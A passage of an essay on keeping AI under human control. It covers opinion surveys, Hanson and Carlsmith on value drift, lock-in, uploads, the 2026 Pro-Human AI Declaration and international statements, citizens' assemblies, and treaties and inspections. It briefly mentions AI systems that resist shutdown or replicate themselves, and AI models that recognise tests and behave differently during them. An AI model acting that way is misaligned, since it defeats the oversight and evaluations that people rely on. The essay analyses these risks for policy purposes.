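Later editions asked about other topics. IE University's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections* (2024) covered 3,006 adults in ten European countries. It found that 79% supported AI in public services for tasks such as managing traffic but opposed it for parole decisions, and that 34% of people aged 18 to 34 would trust an AI app to vote for them. The October 2025 survey, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), has no question about parliament. It asked 3,010 adults whether they would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss. Overall, 90.3% chose the human boss, as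 did at least 84% in every country.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs the Global Dialogues, online surveys in which participants also vote on one another's answers. Its report *How the World Lives with AI* says that in 2025, 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement with the statement about decisions rose slightly in each round between March and August, with about a thousand people per round. The project's year-end review, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58% for nearly the same statement about decisions, but this may be a mix-up with the figure on trust.

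In Round 9, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how much authority they wanted to give AI. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided. 65.8% said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people.

| Question | Share who chose AI |
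|---|---|
| Should an AI take some seats in parliament? (Europeans, 2021) | 51% |
| Could AI decide better for you than your elected representatives? (Round 9) | 36.6% |
| Should AI override rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome? (2025) | 28% |
| Would you prefer a flawless AI boss? (Europeans, 2025) | 9.7% |
| Should an AI make community decisions for you? (Round 9) | 3.7% |

These answers are compatible, because someone can think AI would do better than the local council and still not want it to decide. Many people who say AI could do better than their representatives are probably complaining about the representatives. Delegation was also unpopular in general, as only 8.4% in Round 9 wanted another human to make community decisions for them.

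Round 9 averages 16 people per country, too few to test whether attitudes to AI differ between countries. The participants all had reliable internet access, and 67% were under 35, so they probably like AI more than the average person does. The project says the survey isn't a representative opinion poll. Still, at least 45% of every demographic group measured agreed with one explanation, that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. That explanation concerns the rights of the governed, and it seems to appeal to people across cultures.

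Trust in governments may explain some of the variation. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, found that a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust was highest in India and lowest in Greece. Someone who gives an AI-friendly answer in a survey may only mean that they expect little from politicians.

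This evidence counts against the claim that only Westerners want people to have the final say, but it doesn't show that people should have it. A widely held view can be wrong. For example, a poll in 1750 would have found large majorities against votes for women nearly everywhere.

### The amendment that would have protected slavery

The same thought leads to the charge about generations. Many of the most thoughtful people in the past saw nothing wrong with slavery, the standard example of a moral mistake, and Bentham's Bulldog expects our own society to be making such mistakes too. If people like us keep control for ever, the argument goes, our mistakes could become permanent.

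But permanent human control doesn't require permanent human values. In March 1861 the United States Congress approved a constitutional amendment to stop any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it. Less than five years later, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country. Humans were in control the whole time, but they changed their minds, and some of the people in power were replaced.

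Human control allows moral progress as long as later generations can revise what earlier ones decided. The example also shows how violent that progress can be, since abolition took a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. A wiser ruler might have achieved it sooner. But an AI that Congress had trained on American newspapers in 1861 might well have defended slavery, and it would have stayed in power. Lock-in is therefore at least as serious a danger under AI rule, unless the AI reliably improves its own values, which nobody can yet check.

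### Hanson's descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people are wrong to expect to control the values of whoever comes after them. He argues in his blog post *AI fear is mostly fear of future* that humans are culturally very flexible, and that cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, which will change more than 50 times as fast within the next century or so. At 50 times the current rate, a 40-year-old would have lived through as much change as separates us from ancient Rome. Our human descendants would then have very different values from ours, and might hold power over us while we were still alive.

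Hanson therefore asks why it should matter so much whether our successors are made of metal or flesh. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of later generations, which for humans has mostly been culture for at least ten thousand years. He argues that AI systems will inherit our laws, music, friendship and love of liberty, and so will carry our genes in this sense. He compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth in case the settlers' descendants became more powerful than those who stayed.

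Letting the settlers go might be reasonable, but the people on Earth would be foolish not to agree on terms first, such as a ban on throwing asteroids. They have the most influence before the launch.

The premise requires that living people be able to correct the institutions they live under. It doesn't require them to control the values of the next generation, and Hanson is right that no generation has done so. Children also live for years among the people they will govern before they can vote, while AI "descendants" might not.

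People also disagree about how far human values can drift. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange in which "Katja" suggests that people keep some core values, such as experiencing happiness, because they are a particular kind of biological creature, while AI could value anything. "Robin" answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Neither settles the question, but Katja's argument requires only that biology limits human values more than software limits an AI's.

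Hanson's warning about vetoes is harder to dismiss. He thinks that if people had understood what changes were coming, they would have voted against most of them, and that progress depended partly on their ignorance. He gives nuclear power as a case where people saw a future vividly and refused it. If he is right, a public with firm control over technology might stop many things that later generations would have welcomed. This is a drawback of the premise, though a smaller one if the refusals expire, since later generations can then decide differently.

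### Carlsmith on poultry-keepers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson's worry seriously in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of essays about how agents with different values should share power. He accepts much of the case for fearing misaligned AI but thinks the same case can justify an alarming desire for control.

In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith pointed out that the standard argument for fearing an AI with slightly different values also applies to people. If a powerful optimiser with nearly the right values would ruin the future, then perhaps your best friend or your mother would too, with the same power. The phrase "human values" obscures this by grouping everyone together. Carlsmith says it is an open question whether, after long reflection, people would agree more with one another than with AI.

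Carlsmith still doesn't conclude that people should give up control. He argues that if Hanson were right that values will drift until we would find them horrifying even on full reflection, anyone who cares about the future would have more reason to steer it. He also uses the example of Timothy Treadwell, who lived gently among grizzly bears in Alaska until one of them ate him, to show that a being can deserve respect and still be dangerous.

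Carlsmith's answer is to use the norms people already have for living with those who differ from them, such as tolerance, property and respect for boundaries. Under these norms, your neighbour may spend his afternoons on a hobby you find pointless and arrange his garden as he likes, but he may not torture anyone there. Carlsmith thinks people may also influence the values of future generations and of AI through rational argument, but not through brainwashing. Someone could object that these norms are themselves Western, but unlike most alternatives, they are at least designed for people who don't share a culture.

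### When the rulers have AI

The reply that control stays revisable works only if someone can still revise it. In "On the abolition of man", Carlsmith discusses C.S. Lewis's 1943 book *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis argued that power over nature always means power of some people over others, including power of earlier generations over later ones. He imagined an age that learned to shape human nature, and called the outcome "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

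AI could bring this about even if humans stayed fully in control. Tyrannies have usually weakened because rulers die, heirs have other ideas, and officials stop believing in the regime. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could remove these sources of change by storing a founder's goals without error and enforcing them indefinitely.

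Suppose a regime changes rulers every 20 years, and each change has a one-in-four chance of ending its central policy. The chance that the policy lasts 200 years is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. If AI systems instead enforce the founder's wishes, and only an outside shock with a 0.1% chance of occurring each year can end the policy, its chance of lasting 200 years is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. These invented numbers illustrate how much past moral progress may have depended on succession.

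Democracies are vulnerable too. A parliament could keep every law open to annual review while its schools used AI tutors that taught each child never to want a change. After thirty years parliament would still vote, but the result would be certain. Lewis compared teachers who pass on what they themselves believe to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and those who shape pupils for purposes the pupils know nothing about to poultry-keepers. Revisable control requires that the next generation hear arguments against the present generation's views and be allowed to outvote it.

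Carlsmith notes that even a decision made by everyone now alive would involve very few people compared with all those it might bind. So the reply holds for human control with regular turnover, expiring powers and limits on conditioning, but not for a ruler or a generation that uses AI to do without those safeguards.

### Uploads and implants

If human control lasts for centuries, it may become unclear who is human. Paralysed people already use brain implants to operate computers, and nobody thinks they should lose the vote for it. Later implants might improve memory, suggest decisions, or make them. An implant that only speeds up a voter's reading leaves the choice with the voter. But if an implant suggests decisions and its manufacturer can change the suggestions overnight, the manufacturer has gained influence over every vote that depends on them, even though the voters are still biologically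 human.

An upload would be a working copy of a person's brain on a computer. This is a distant prospect, since the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion. But an upload would remember a human childhood, and its family might well insist that it was still the same person.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a society of such uploads, many of them running about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. At that speed, a year of experience takes less than nine hours, and a thirty-day public consultation feels to them like 82 years. If an upload became prime minister, ordinary voters could supervise her about as well as they could supervise a superintelligence. A rule that reserved power for "humans" would allow her to govern if being human depends on where a mind came from.

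If being human depends on biology instead, the rule would exclude Grandma even if she ran at normal speed, had no copies and couldn't be edited. A better test is whether the public can still correct and replace whoever holds power. Under that test, Grandma could keep her vote, and the fast prime minister would have to slow down or resign.

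## How agreement on the premise could be built

People can agree that voters should be able to remove a prime minister without first deciding whether an uploaded grandmother is human. They can support the same rule for different reasons, as the bishop and the safety engineer could once they dropped the preamble. John Rawls and Cass Sunstein both described how people do this but differed on how much agreement it takes.

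### Rawls and Sunstein

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the political philosopher John Rawls asked how a free society could stay stable when its citizens would never agree about religion or the good life. He answered that they could form an "overlapping consensus", in which everyone accepts the same basic political principles for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. He contrasted this with a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in parts of sixteenth-century Europe. Both thought that a ruler should enforce the true faith, so where they tolerated each other, it was mostly because neither side could win. That kind of toleration ends when one side gets stronger. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power because its members accept the principles for moral reasons rather than out of weakness.

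In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Sunstein described a less demanding kind of agreement, the "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people settle a particular case without agreeing on the theory behind it. Two judges may disagree about whether punishment should deter crime or give offenders what they deserve, and still agree that ten years is too long for stealing a bicycle. Sunstein also noticed that people sometimes agree on an abstract principle but not on what follows from it. Nearly all Americans support free speech, for example, but disagree about flag-burning. Current agreement about human control looks more like the agreement about free speech than the one between the judges.

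In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. Researchers worried about present harms, such as biased software, often seemed to be in a separate camp from those worried about far more capable future systems. Stix and Maas suggested that the two groups work together on policies both already had reason to want, such as protecting the public's ability to make informed decisions, without first settling whose worry mattered more. But people who never agreed on their reasons have little shared basis for deciding new cases.

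### Four people and one bill

Suppose a bill would forbid ministries to depend on any AI system their ministers can't overrule, correct or switch off. A trade unionist supports it because her members can bargain only while their employer needs them, and a ministry that can't run without its AI has probably stopped needing them. A bishop thinks that God made people answerable for one another and that they can't pass this duty to a machine. A national-security conservative wants soldiers and officials to answer to an elected president, and worries that whoever supplies the software, or hacks it, could command them instead. A utilitarian, who judges policies only by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, thinks nobody can yet verify an AI's values, so it's worth giving up a little to be able to correct it.

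All four would vote for this bill, but other proposals would divide them.

| Proposal | Trade unionist | Bishop | Conservative | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate a port, with two managers who can stop it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let a weapon choose its own targets under a general's orders | Probably no | No | Yes | Depends on the casualties |
| Admit foreign inspectors to the country's data centres | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
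| Install an AI that has been proven to govern better, permanently | No | No | No | Yes |
| Give legal rights to an AI that can probably suffer | No | No | No | Yes |

Real bishops and utilitarians vary, but in four of the five rows, three people agree and one doesn't, and the one who disagrees isn't always the same person. A coalition like this can have a majority for almost every clause it discusses and still lose a member each time it adds one.

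The four also differ in how firmly they would stick to the original bill. Rawls thought utilitarians could join an overlapping consensus because people know too little about how institutions work to calculate what would be best. Utilitarians might therefore accept shared principles as a workable approximation. If AI removed that ignorance, the utilitarian would lose this reason for supporting the bill. The conservative might support the bill only while China's AI was about as good as America's, and drop it once his country had a decisive lead. In Rawls's terms, he would have agreed to a truce. The bishop would keep supporting the bill in either case.

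### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The main attempt to build such a coalition is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute and its allies launched on 4 March 2026. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and then ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans. The leading AI companies had no part in the drafting. Their absence made it easier to agree on terms such as criminal penalties for executives, but it also meant that the companies that would have to follow the principles hadn't accepted any of them.

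The 33 principles fall under five headings. Under "Keeping Humans in Charge", the signatories want people to have the "authority and capacity" to understand, guide, prohibit and override AI systems. Capacity matters because someone can have authority without it, like a minister who signs a thousand papers without reading them. The signatories want an off switch for every powerful system and a ban on systems that can replicate or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. They repeat the 2025 open letter's demand for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Other principles are less obviously about control, including one against letting AI replace family, friendship and faith communities.

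By late November, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The range of signatories is more impressive than the totals, since the published list of organisations includes an online travel guide and shows several names twice.

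However, the original text, which the Future of Life Institute dated 26–28 January, commits signatories only to "the spirit" of the principles. A phrase like this was probably unavoidable. If a typical supporter had a 95% chance of accepting each of the 33 principles, independently of the others, only about 18% of supporters would accept them all. The phrase lets people who object to a few principles sign, but readers can't tell from a signature which principles the signatory objects to.

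Two organisations made their reservations public. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American trade union federation, issued a separate statement supporting the spirit of the principles and affirming the five headings. It added that work is essential to human dignity, that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable, and that workers need stronger bargaining rights and a say in AI research. A coalition that includes opponents of organised labour could hardly have included all of this in the Declaration. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, signed but noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more detail.

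Mustafa Suleyman's signature shows how broadly the phrase can be interpreted. He runs Microsoft's attempt to build what it calls "Humanist Superintelligence", but he has signed a declaration that would prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. He may think "superintelligence" means something different in each case, but a signatory who agrees only with the spirit of the declaration doesn't have to explain the difference.

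The Declaration is therefore a bargain as well as an overlapping consensus. The churches got clauses on family, the unions got one on shared prosperity, and safety researchers got the ban on superintelligence. Everyone seems to share the principles on human control, but a legislator can't assume that the whole coalition would fight for any one of the other provisions.

### What 80% of voters chose

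The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) presents the principles as extremely popular. The institute surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February and asked them to choose between two visions of AI. The vision the institute calls pro-human was chosen by 80%, and the other by 10%. Even among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 73% chose the pro-human vision and 14% the other.

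But each option bundled several ideas together. As the institute summarises it, the popular option combined AI that serves people without replacing them, humans staying in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. The unpopular option combined fast progress, few heavy rules, safety mainly through engineering and real-world testing, and reliance on markets to determine what works, but it didn't put AI in charge of anything. Someone who cared only about privacy would have picked the popular option, and so would a parent worried about chatbots. Nobody could choose human control together with light regulation, which is roughly what many company heads say they want.

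A narrower question in the same poll is better evidence. On that question, 77% wanted AI to stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop systems, while 11% preferred to give AI more independence for speed and scale. On the superintelligence ban, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. The margin of error is 4.7 points, which is far too small to change these results. A more serious problem is that people tend to agree with statements in surveys, and many of the other questions only asked whether they agreed.

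The institute also has a stake in the answer, since Hardin reports that it was planning to spend up to $8 million on a campaign for AI regulation. Its launch release also doesn't quite match the poll report. The release names human control as the most popular principle, with 83%, but the report gives 85% for the power to override AI.

Pollsters with less at stake have found similar attitudes to regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9% preferred speed. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to win the AI race, so it had no obvious reason to look for that result. Pew Research Center, which takes no position on AI policy, asked a different question in 2024 and found that a smaller majority, 58% of adults, worried the government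 wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried it would go too far.

So the 80% isn't just a product of the institute's wording. But Gallup and Pew asked about rules, and someone can want strict rules without caring who has the final say. The survey answers closest to the premise are still those in the Global Dialogues, where about two thirds of respondents said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under.

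### Presidents, popes and a summit in Barbados

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't need to share a theory to agree on this, because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The agreement closely fits Sunstein's model. But it is narrow, it required little of either side, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it. An AI system could also write the warning that a president has six minutes to read before deciding, without violating the agreement's wording.

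On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a much broader statement. The full text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asserts that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The leaders want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call with Finland's president. He compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland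 propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement isn't binding and doesn't set the thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France weren't among the first signatories. The foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates did sign, alongside the leaders of some of the world's strongest democracies. They could sign because the text requires only that humans, not necessarily the public, keep control.

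Critics thought the leaders had asked for too little. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, who said that governments were losing control of the companies, not of a technology. He expected a treaty to take years and wanted governments to enforce existing laws now, with prison or huge fines for offenders. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called for licences, liability, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and a ban from national markets for companies that don't meet basic safety requirements.

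**Pope Leo XIV** appealed on 30 October for decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force to stay under effective and informed human supervision, and called machines "tools, not persons" (NDTV, 2026). He also urged countries to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He objected to legal personhood for AI because it could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". An atheist could accept that argument. Rawls thought that citizens should defend basic laws with reasons like this, which others can accept whatever their religion.

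The Paris Call of 9 November is more practical. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and create ways to interrupt their models. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the participants and adds that the French presidency specified no timetable or sanctions.

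Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. They called on states to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, which Guterres wants within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and no named donors for a proposed fund of about three billion dollars to help poorer countries. It also reports that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where the pope had hoped for progress, were only extended to 2028.

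Poorer countries need that help to check anything for themselves. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Gill also said that 32 states now supported the September call.

### The case against international control

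The American government opposes most of this. In February it joined 85 other countries in a summit statement in New Delhi, but Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that the statement's measures were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. In September he told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures, and that America wanted its allies to share the benefits, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). That month Trump convened several top executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as focused mainly on self-regulation.

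Someone can believe firmly in the premise of human control and still not want a UN agency to enforce it. Governments that use AI to watch their own citizens would probably be members and have a say in the agency's standards. Its rules might be out of date by the time everyone had agreed on them. Honest countries might also follow the rules while others cheated, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

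At the same Security Council meeting, though, Altman and Amodei asked governments to set safeguards, and Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Company heads may ask for regulation because they expect to shape it, but their requests still make it hard to argue that self-regulation is enough.

The heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose slowing down, according to The Brussels Times. Both have a financial reason, since Nvidia sells the chips and Meta is trying to catch up, but they could be right that slowing down isn't necessary. Their position is also compatible with the premise. They disagree with Amodei about how much time people need to stay in control, and Meta's own chief AI officer wrote against a handover to AI during the November dispute.

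China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its AI technology, and promoted open-source models. These let many more people use and change AI without relying on an American company. But once people everywhere have copied a model, no government or developer can switch off all the copies.

### Words, red lines and verification

People can agree about human control at three levels:

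- **Words:** they endorse a general statement, such as that humans should stay in control.
- **Red lines:** they name something that nobody may build or do, such as letting AI launch a nuclear weapon.
- **Verification:** they let somebody else check that they are keeping their promise.

Agreement gets harder at each level. A company can endorse human control without changing a product. Constantin reported that Amodei accused his rivals of more or less this when he complained about slogans. To respect a red line, a company has to give something up, and verification means letting outsiders find out if it crossed the line.

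| Document | Words | Red lines | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | On nuclear weapons only | No launch decision by AI | None |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Yes | Several, but only in "spirit" | Demands independent oversight |
| Call by 20 countries, September 2026 | Yes | None | Asks states to explore an institution |
| Pope Leo XIV, October 2026 | Yes | Autonomous weapons and AI personhood | Asks for independent oversight |
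| Paris Call, November 2026 | Treats loss of control as a risk | Models must be possible to interrupt | Promises outside evaluations, without sanctions |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | Asks for a common basis for safety | None | Asks for independent testing |

None of these documents combines a precise red line with a working way to check compliance. Biden and Xi agreed on a clear line, but nobody can verify that it is being kept. In Paris, companies promised to admit inspectors but didn't specify what result would stop a release. OpenAI's later proposal for common capability limits would combine the two if developers agreed on a limit and let outsiders measure capabilities against it, which they haven't yet done.

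Many governments and campaigners have now endorsed the words, so another general declaration would add little unless China or the United States joined it.

### Asking the public

Citizens' assemblies could help turn general statements into specific red lines. Organisers choose ordinary people roughly at random, give them several weekends to question experts and one another, and ask for specific recommendations. In Ireland, politicians had avoided abortion for years. In 2017, 64% of a 99-member assembly voted to allow it for any reason, and the following year 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly showed politicians that a clear answer was possible, though it didn't necessarily change many minds.

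An assembly can also achieve nothing. In 2004, 160 citizens in British Columbia recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. The province kept its old system because only 58% of voters supported the change in a referendum, and the government had required 60%. An assembly on AI would need a promise beforehand about what would happen to its recommendations. It could sensibly decide whether an AI may set prison sentences, but it couldn't check whether anybody had obeyed that decision.

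Microsoft is trying a weaker form of public participation. In September it published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for its own models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that models must let people interrupt, correct or shut them down, and that neither the businesses that deploy them nor their users can override this. A model that can't finish a task without breaking a rule should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. The code's red lines apply only to Microsoft, which can change them.

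Microsoft held focus groups before publishing the draft and then invited comments for six weeks. EconoTimes later described the consultation as lasting nine weeks, so the company may have extended it. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) lists some of the consultation's questions, including where the language is too loose to evaluate and how to make "human flourishing" more concrete. These are good questions, but there is no evidence yet that the answers matter, because Microsoft does not plan to use the revised code until 2027. It has promised to publish what it learned, and readers could then compare the two versions to see whether any public comment made a rule stricter.

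Responses to open consultations also come only from people who choose to take part, and some may be fake. In 2017, the US telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments on internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI makes fake comments easier to write and harder to recognise, so a randomly chosen panel is probably a better guide to what the public thinks.

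The code provides an example of agreement without shared reasons. Microsoft asserts that its models aren't conscious and rejects any talk of their welfare, while Anthropic thinks Claude might have some moral status. Yet both companies want their models to accept correction and shutdown, so they could support a common rule requiring this today. They would probably disagree if researchers found good evidence that a model could suffer, because Anthropic would then have a reason to limit what people may do to it, and Microsoft has already ruled that reason out.

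### Standards, inspectors and buyers

A shared technical standard could make "humans can shut it down" testable, for example by setting a time limit for stopping every copy of a model. Companies could then compare results without agreeing on why control matters. In *Microsoft AI chief*, Herrera (2026) reports that Suleyman told Fortune coordination between companies would mean telling third parties how capable their models are.

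However, standards are often slow to develop. The EU asked its standards bodies to finish detailed rules for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties themselves, including those on human oversight.

Companies can also cheat. In 2015 it came out that Volkswagen had programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. University researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI models increasingly recognise tests too, even when nobody has programmed them to, so inspectors would need to watch the models in real use.

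Treaties with inspection have the best record among these methods, but that record is mixed. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. For 13 years, each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The two governments distrusted each other deeply, so inspection doesn't depend on shared values. But the treaty ended in 2019, after the Americans accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. The IAEA, Støre's model for AI, failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s because its inspectors mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Many countries later gave its inspectors wider access.

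In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties and concluded that, outside trade and finance, most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to help. None of the 2026 documents has one, which is discouraging. The finding also suggests that inspections won't be enough if violators face no consequences when caught.

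Denying market access is one possible penalty. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The EU could impose such a condition without American or Chinese consent, although Washington might retaliate with tariffs.

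Even a small country could start with Mottley's proposal to make an off switch a condition of purchase, so that Barbados can stop using any AI it has bought. A government could write this into its contracts and run a withdrawal test before making the final payment. The unionist would like the trained staff this requires, and the conservative would like not having to depend on a foreign supplier. The bishop and the utilitarian could support it for the same reasons as the original bill.

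A company might refuse to sell to Barbados on those terms, since the country has fewer than 300,000 people. The 32 states that support the September call would be harder to refuse if they bought AI together. Countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have bought vaccines this way since the late 1970s and usually pay less as a result, although a lower price is easier to win than control over how a product works. The contract would also cover only the systems these governments buy, so it would give them no power over a company in California that was training a successor.
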